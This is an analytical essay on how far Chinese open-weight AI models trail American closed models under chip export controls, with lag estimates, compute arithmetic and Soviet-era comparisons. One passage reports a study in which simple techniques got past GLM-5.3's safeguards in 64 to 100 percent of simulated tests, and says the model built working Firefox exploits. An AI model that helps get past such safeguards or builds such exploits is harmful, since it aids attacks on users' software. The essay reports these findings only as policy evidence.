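Huawei's chips are about four years behind Nvidia's, but Chinese AI models are only months behind American ones. In December 2026 the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares its score on a broad index of tests with those of closed models, which customers can use only through their developers. Claude Fable 5.1, from the American developer Anthropic, had reached the same level 93 days earlier, so on 3 December the lag was about three months.

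A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. It was 64 days when Moonshot published the parameters on 4 November. According to She Zongming (佘宗明, 2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, Moonshot had launched the model on 24 October, and counting to that date would make the lag 53 days.

The lag in cybersecurity is longer. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, scored 157, and GPT-5.5, released in April, scored 162. GLM-5.3 was therefore six to seven months behind in October, by which time the best closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

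Other measurements give a similar range. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found a gap of four to seven months for slightly older Chinese models, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several more estimates, including one based on how well models understand photographs of half-built furniture.

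| What the test covers | Date | Lag (months) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | October 2025 | 3 | Epoch AI |
| General ability | January–May 2026 | 4 | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity | July 2026 | 4–7 | AISI |
| Furniture assembly | September 2026 | 7 | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 | Mantell and Stewart |
| General ability | December 2026 | 3 | Raschka |

The true lag is probably somewhat longer than most of these figures. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Developers can prepare a model for a public benchmark, deliberately or not. American companies may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

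Not all of the lag is due to the embargo. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the closed frontier in Raschka's comparison, almost twice as far behind as Kimi, even though Amazon can buy any chip it wants.

### Why the models are closer than the chips

A developer with slower chips can use more of them, run them for longer or find a method that needs less computing. The size of the frontier training runs also makes a shortage of computing power look smaller when it is expressed as time. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. A developer with a fifth of the leader's computing power could therefore train the model that the leader trained one year ago, using the same methods. In general:

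*model lag in years = log(leader's computing power ÷ follower's) ÷ log(5)*

The United States has received about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10 percent, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. A sevenfold difference implies a lag of about 15 months, inferred from Epoch AI's figures. The estimate is rough because a developer's largest training run matters more than a national total, and American companies use much of their computing power to serve customers. But the measured lag is only three to ten months, so Chinese developers seem to be doing better than expected from their share of the chips.

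More efficient methods are one reason. Moonshot credits the improvement in Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, to its own design work. According to She Zongming, this included a new way to adjust the model's parameters during training, a different way to relate words in a text to each other, and a structure that uses only part of the model for each word. A shortage of chips gives developers a strong reason to look for such methods. But American developers can adopt any that Moonshot publishes, so these methods may not narrow the gap for long.

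Published research helps Chinese developers more than IBM's manuals helped Soviet engineers. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most current language models, and anyone with enough chips could use it. Soviet engineers who had read IBM's manuals still needed a factory that could make the circuits. Software is the closer Soviet parallel because it was easy to copy, although the Soviet Union fell years behind in that too.

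Chinese developers also learn directly from American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted in this way. She Zongming objects that Moonshot's K3.1 Pro improved on its predecessor even after American developers had strengthened their defences against distillation. The objection is reasonable but weak, since Moonshot could have collected the answers earlier, and Chinese developers had released no flagship model for about three months before K3.1 Pro. But distillation would not give Moonshot a new model structure. China's progress probably comes partly from distillation and partly from its developers' own work.

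Distillation goes against one of the Bucy Report's main findings, that a finished product reveals little about how to make it, because developers can train one language model on another's answers. In this respect, American developers reveal more when they sell access to a model than Intel did when it sold a processor. Neither the House committee nor the Bucy panels made this comparison, but it suggests that know-how is harder to protect in AI than in chipmaking.

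The last reason is that Chinese developers still use many American chips. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, 2026), citing the South China Morning Post, estimates that China rents foreign computing power equivalent to 1 million Nvidia H100s in 2026 and will rent the equivalent of 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is larger than Huawei's expected output for the year. Chinese developers also use stockpiled and smuggled chips.

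The lag at the end of 2026 therefore shows what Chinese developers achieved while the embargo was leaking. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) describes how Washington and the American developers moved in November to block smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation at the same time. Any effect on models would appear later, because developers trained the current models before the restrictions began.

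### How China differs from the Soviet Union

Chinese developers absorb technology far better than Soviet factories did. SemiAnalysis finds that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many commercially valuable coding tasks, which makes them useful to ordinary customers as well as impressive in tests. Soviet computers often failed once they left the laboratory and had to work for people with no special priority.

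Chinese companies and local governments have stockpiled AI chips inefficiently, which Galeev and Sastry compare to how Soviet ministries and enterprises competed for the same Western machines. A truck factory, weapons plants, Intourist and the Olympic Committee might all pursue one IBM computer. The Chinese government hopes to coordinate its provinces better through what it calls a unified national market. China also has an advantage over the Soviet Union, because idle chips cost Chinese companies money, while Soviet factories lost almost nothing by leaving machines idle.

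A large home market offsets some of the embargo's effects. Huawei can expect to sell every accelerator it makes, and high volume gives its engineers the defective chips they need to improve yields. Soviet chip factories spread a much smaller output over about 20 types of processor. China also has customers abroad, while Soviet computers rarely reached even other Eastern bloc countries, according to Galeev and Sastry. The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese open-weight models were widely used across the American economy and thought the United States had no alternative that could compete on price and performance.

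Chinese AI models can succeed abroad even if Chinese chips do not, so the models' foreign sales help Huawei less than they seem to. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services help Chinese models spread. A company in Ohio that runs Moonshot's Kimi on Nvidia chips, for example, helps Moonshot's reputation but buys nothing from Huawei.

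China also has much better access to foreign experts than the Soviet Union did. Very few people in the Soviet Union had learned computer engineering in the United States, and Galeev and Sastry treat Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, two Americans who went to work in the Soviet Union, as rare exceptions. China has recruited specialists from ASML and TSMC, along with top graduates from universities around the world. If the Bucy Report was right that practical know-how matters most, these specialists may be more valuable to China than smuggled chips. They can help China build an EUV machine, although they cannot make up for the lack of one in the meantime.

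Allied unity is harder to compare. COCOM began before most of the computer industry existed, and its members shared a fairly clear enemy. Today the United States must build a coalition after the competition has started, and its partners have more to lose. Lind and Mastanduno's *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that Washington has more at stake in security than its partners do, while Europe and East Asia have more at stake in trade with China. American officials have nevertheless asked Japan and the Netherlands to stop their companies' staff from servicing machines in Chinese factories, which is a greater demand on an ally than refusing a new sale.

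But a coalition against China needs fewer members than COCOM did. One Dutch company makes EUV machines, one Taiwanese company makes most of the best processors, and three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory. COCOM had to watch many firms in many countries, any of which might sell a computer or a milling machine. A small group of suppliers is easier to supervise, though a single defection would do more damage. This is an inference from the industry's structure, but it is a reason to be somewhat less pessimistic than Lind and Mastanduno.

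Galeev and Sastry think China can retaliate through the chip supply chain in ways the Soviet Union never could, especially by withholding rare earth minerals. That threat could make Washington hesitate to add new controls or lead an ally to drop existing ones. But China would probably gain more from threatening an embargo than from imposing one. James Lewis's warning would apply to China too, because a long embargo would give other governments a reason to pay for mines and refineries that cannot compete with Chinese ones today.

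### CUDA and IBM's operating systems

Nvidia's customers depend on CUDA, the software they use to program its chips. It includes libraries of fast routines for common calculations and tools that translate programs into instructions for the chips. Many developers know CUDA well and have spent years writing programs with it, much as IBM's customers had spent years writing programs for its mainframes. This comparison is an inference, but it helps explain why Huawei's position differs from that of the Ryad designers.

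The Ryad designers wanted IBM's whole program library, but large language models need much less software. They repeat a fairly small number of operations an enormous number of times, and most researchers write their programs in a framework such as PyTorch, which works with different kinds of chip. A developer with a few important models can have specialists rewrite the most used routines, as the teams that programmed TaihuLight did. Huawei could therefore write its own software, CANN, instead of cloning Nvidia's chip.

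That choice spares Huawei the problem faced by the Ryad designers, who could not leave IBM's architecture without abandoning their users' programs. But it also means that Chinese developers cannot simply move their work to Huawei's chips. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train a model on Ascend chips shows how much trouble the difference can cause. Training is harder to support than serving, because a small fault can spoil weeks of work by thousands of chips, and researchers constantly try new operations that nobody has yet written fast routines for. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) points out that software determines how much of the hardware's capacity customers use, so part of Huawei's gap with Nvidia does not appear in the specifications.

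An embargo probably makes Chinese developers less dependent on CUDA. While they can buy or rent Nvidia chips, they have little reason to put up with the faults in Huawei's CANN. Without that option, they have to report the faults and help Huawei fix them, and each repair makes CANN more useful to the next customer. The embargo on the Soviet Union did not reduce dependence on IBM's software in this way, because users could copy it for free. AI models that write code may also make conversion less work than it was for the young programmers who adapted IBM's systems by hand, but how much less is uncertain because the difficulty often lies in finding out why a large system fails.

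### Fixed or moving?

For some purposes an AI developer only has to reach a fixed level of capability, while for others it has to keep up with a moving frontier. Cyberattack capability is a recent example of a fixed target that was reached late. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own, and gave access only to trusted defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, had similar abilities about five months later. In the paper's simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI's scores also put the two models fairly close together.

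An attacker can break into a badly protected computer without the best model. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six versions, at about $1,000 each, before the fixes had reached users. An older tool was good enough, as with Iran's obsolete centrifuges, but the delay was five months, compared with the roughly 18 years Iran needed to get from its first drawings to a working cascade.

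Five months can still be valuable. Defenders with access to Mythos Preview used the time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, and GLM-5.3 cannot exploit the ones they repair. The harm a model can do through hacking therefore depends partly on what defenders have already fixed. There is no similar defence against enriched uranium, because a rival's better centrifuges do not make it less dangerous.

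Commercial competition is more like chasing a moving target. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up. Once an open model can do a particular task, the price of that task falls sharply, but by then some customers want something harder. Last year's abilities are enough for a company that only needs to sort its invoices, but not for one that has to sell the best coding assistant.

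Relative computing capacity matters even when two countries have equally good models, because the one with more chips can run more copies. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is among the largest in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images of its cooling equipment to estimate that it has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much, and they expect Horinger to remain far behind it until at least 2028. If both sites ran the same model, the American one could run about 14 times as many copies to do research, write software or look for weaknesses in the other side's networks. This is an inference, and it assumes the extra copies would have useful work to do.

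A government may also choose targets that suit the chips it has. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that industry constraints and government policy have led Chinese developers to pursue progress in areas other than frontier capability. The Chinese model Kimi, for example, has a low price and downloadable parameters, which could win customers who would never pay for the best model. An embargo aimed at frontier capability does less to stop a competitor that has chosen to compete on other things, such as price.

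### An illustration: hardware four years behind

Suppose two developers each spend $1 billion on chips, but one can buy only chips that are four years behind. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, it has doubled twice since those chips were new, so the second developer gets a quarter as much. The share for any doubling time is:

*share of the leader's computing power = 2^(−4 ÷ doubling time in years)*

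Epoch AI estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, with a likely range of 1.4 to 2.3 years.

| Doubling time | What the second developer's money buys |
|---|---|
| 2 years (the simple case) | 25% |
| 1.7 years (current estimate) | 20% |
| 1.4 years (fast end of the range) | 14% |
| 2.3 years (slow end of the range) | 30% |

At the current rate of progress, a dollar spent on hardware four years behind buys about a fifth as much computing power as a dollar spent on the latest hardware. This estimate assumes steady progress, but performance per dollar barely rose until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled in a year. Huawei's prices also do not fit the estimate exactly. At the prices assumed in the comparison of the Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's B300, the Huawei chip offers about 30 percent as much computing power per dollar.

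If the second developer only wanted to match the leader's current system, and only chips improved, it would have to wait four years to run such a system at the price the leader pays now. But methods improve too. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten a year. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) puts the fall at a factor of 13 a year since 2023. At those rates, a developer facing a fivefold disadvantage would reach the leader's current price in about eight to twelve months.

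The calculation assumes that the second developer learns the new methods as quickly as the leader and that its chips keep improving at the same pace. It also covers only the price of running a model, and the price of training one may change differently. Neither Epoch AI nor Gundlach and colleagues combine the figures in this way, but the calculation shows why a developer whose chips are years behind can reach a fixed capability after a short wait. Better methods do not help that developer catch up with the leader, because the leader benefits from them too and still gets five times as much computing for the same money.

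### What the three explanations predict

If denial delays sanctioned developers, Chinese models should fall further behind during 2027, now that the United States is restricting rented chips as well as exported ones. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Parekh and Ahmed, 2026) puts the lag at up to nine months, and a simple calculation gives about the same number. Rented chips provide roughly as much computing power as Huawei's output for 2026, so losing them would cut the combined supply from those two sources by about half. With training runs growing fivefold a year, halving the computing power sets a developer back about five months, which would turn a four-month lag into nine. This calculation ignores chips that Chinese companies already own, so the real effect should be smaller or slower.

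Nine months would be a small gain for so large an effort, which is the main weakness of this view. After four years of American controls on AI chips, a Chinese developer matched a dangerous cyber capability within about five months. Supporters can correctly reply that the controls leaked until now, but if the leaks close and the lag still does not grow, they have to accept that as evidence against their view. A longer lag would not completely vindicate them either. American developers strengthened their defences against distillation at about the same time, so a weaker Chinese model in 2027 might lack training material rather than chips.

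If the target's own economy determines how far it lags, China's lag should stay near its present range, because it has skilled engineers, competing companies and demanding customers. Changes in Chinese policy would also matter more than changes in American rules. For example, forcing developers to use Ascend chips before CANN is ready could slow them more than losing some smuggled chips. If the measured lag stayed between three and seven months through 2027, even though developers had actually lost access to rented chips, that would be strong evidence for this view.

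Huawei's own chips are the best evidence against this view, because they became slower once SMIC had to make the dies, even though Huawei's engineers were as skilled as before. China absorbs technology well, so access may now be the constraint. Lind and Mastanduno's argument about Chinese skill explains why China will find substitutes, but does not show that they will be good enough or arrive soon enough.

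The view that denial builds the rival's industry is mainly about the years after 2027. If it is right, Chinese developers will train most of their models on Huawei chips, Huawei's CANN software will improve as they use it, and Huawei will eventually sell complete systems abroad. Huawei's lag should fall well below four years, and customers should stay with it even if they can buy Nvidia chips again. Parekh already describes Huawei as central to China's AI effort, so the first of these predictions is coming true.

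The forecasts for Huawei's output give this view less support. Somala and Bye think Huawei will almost certainly not catch up with Nvidia by 2030 and will probably stay around four years behind in both chip performance and total computing power. A protected home market does not provide EUV machines. China has also refused Nvidia's H200s itself, which makes it even harder to credit any success to the American embargo. Lewis could answer that an industry needs longer than four years to mature, and that answer would be much more convincing if China gets working EUV machines in the 2030s. Until then, the equipment controls, which Lewis supports, seem to be holding back the industry that the chip controls were supposed to create.
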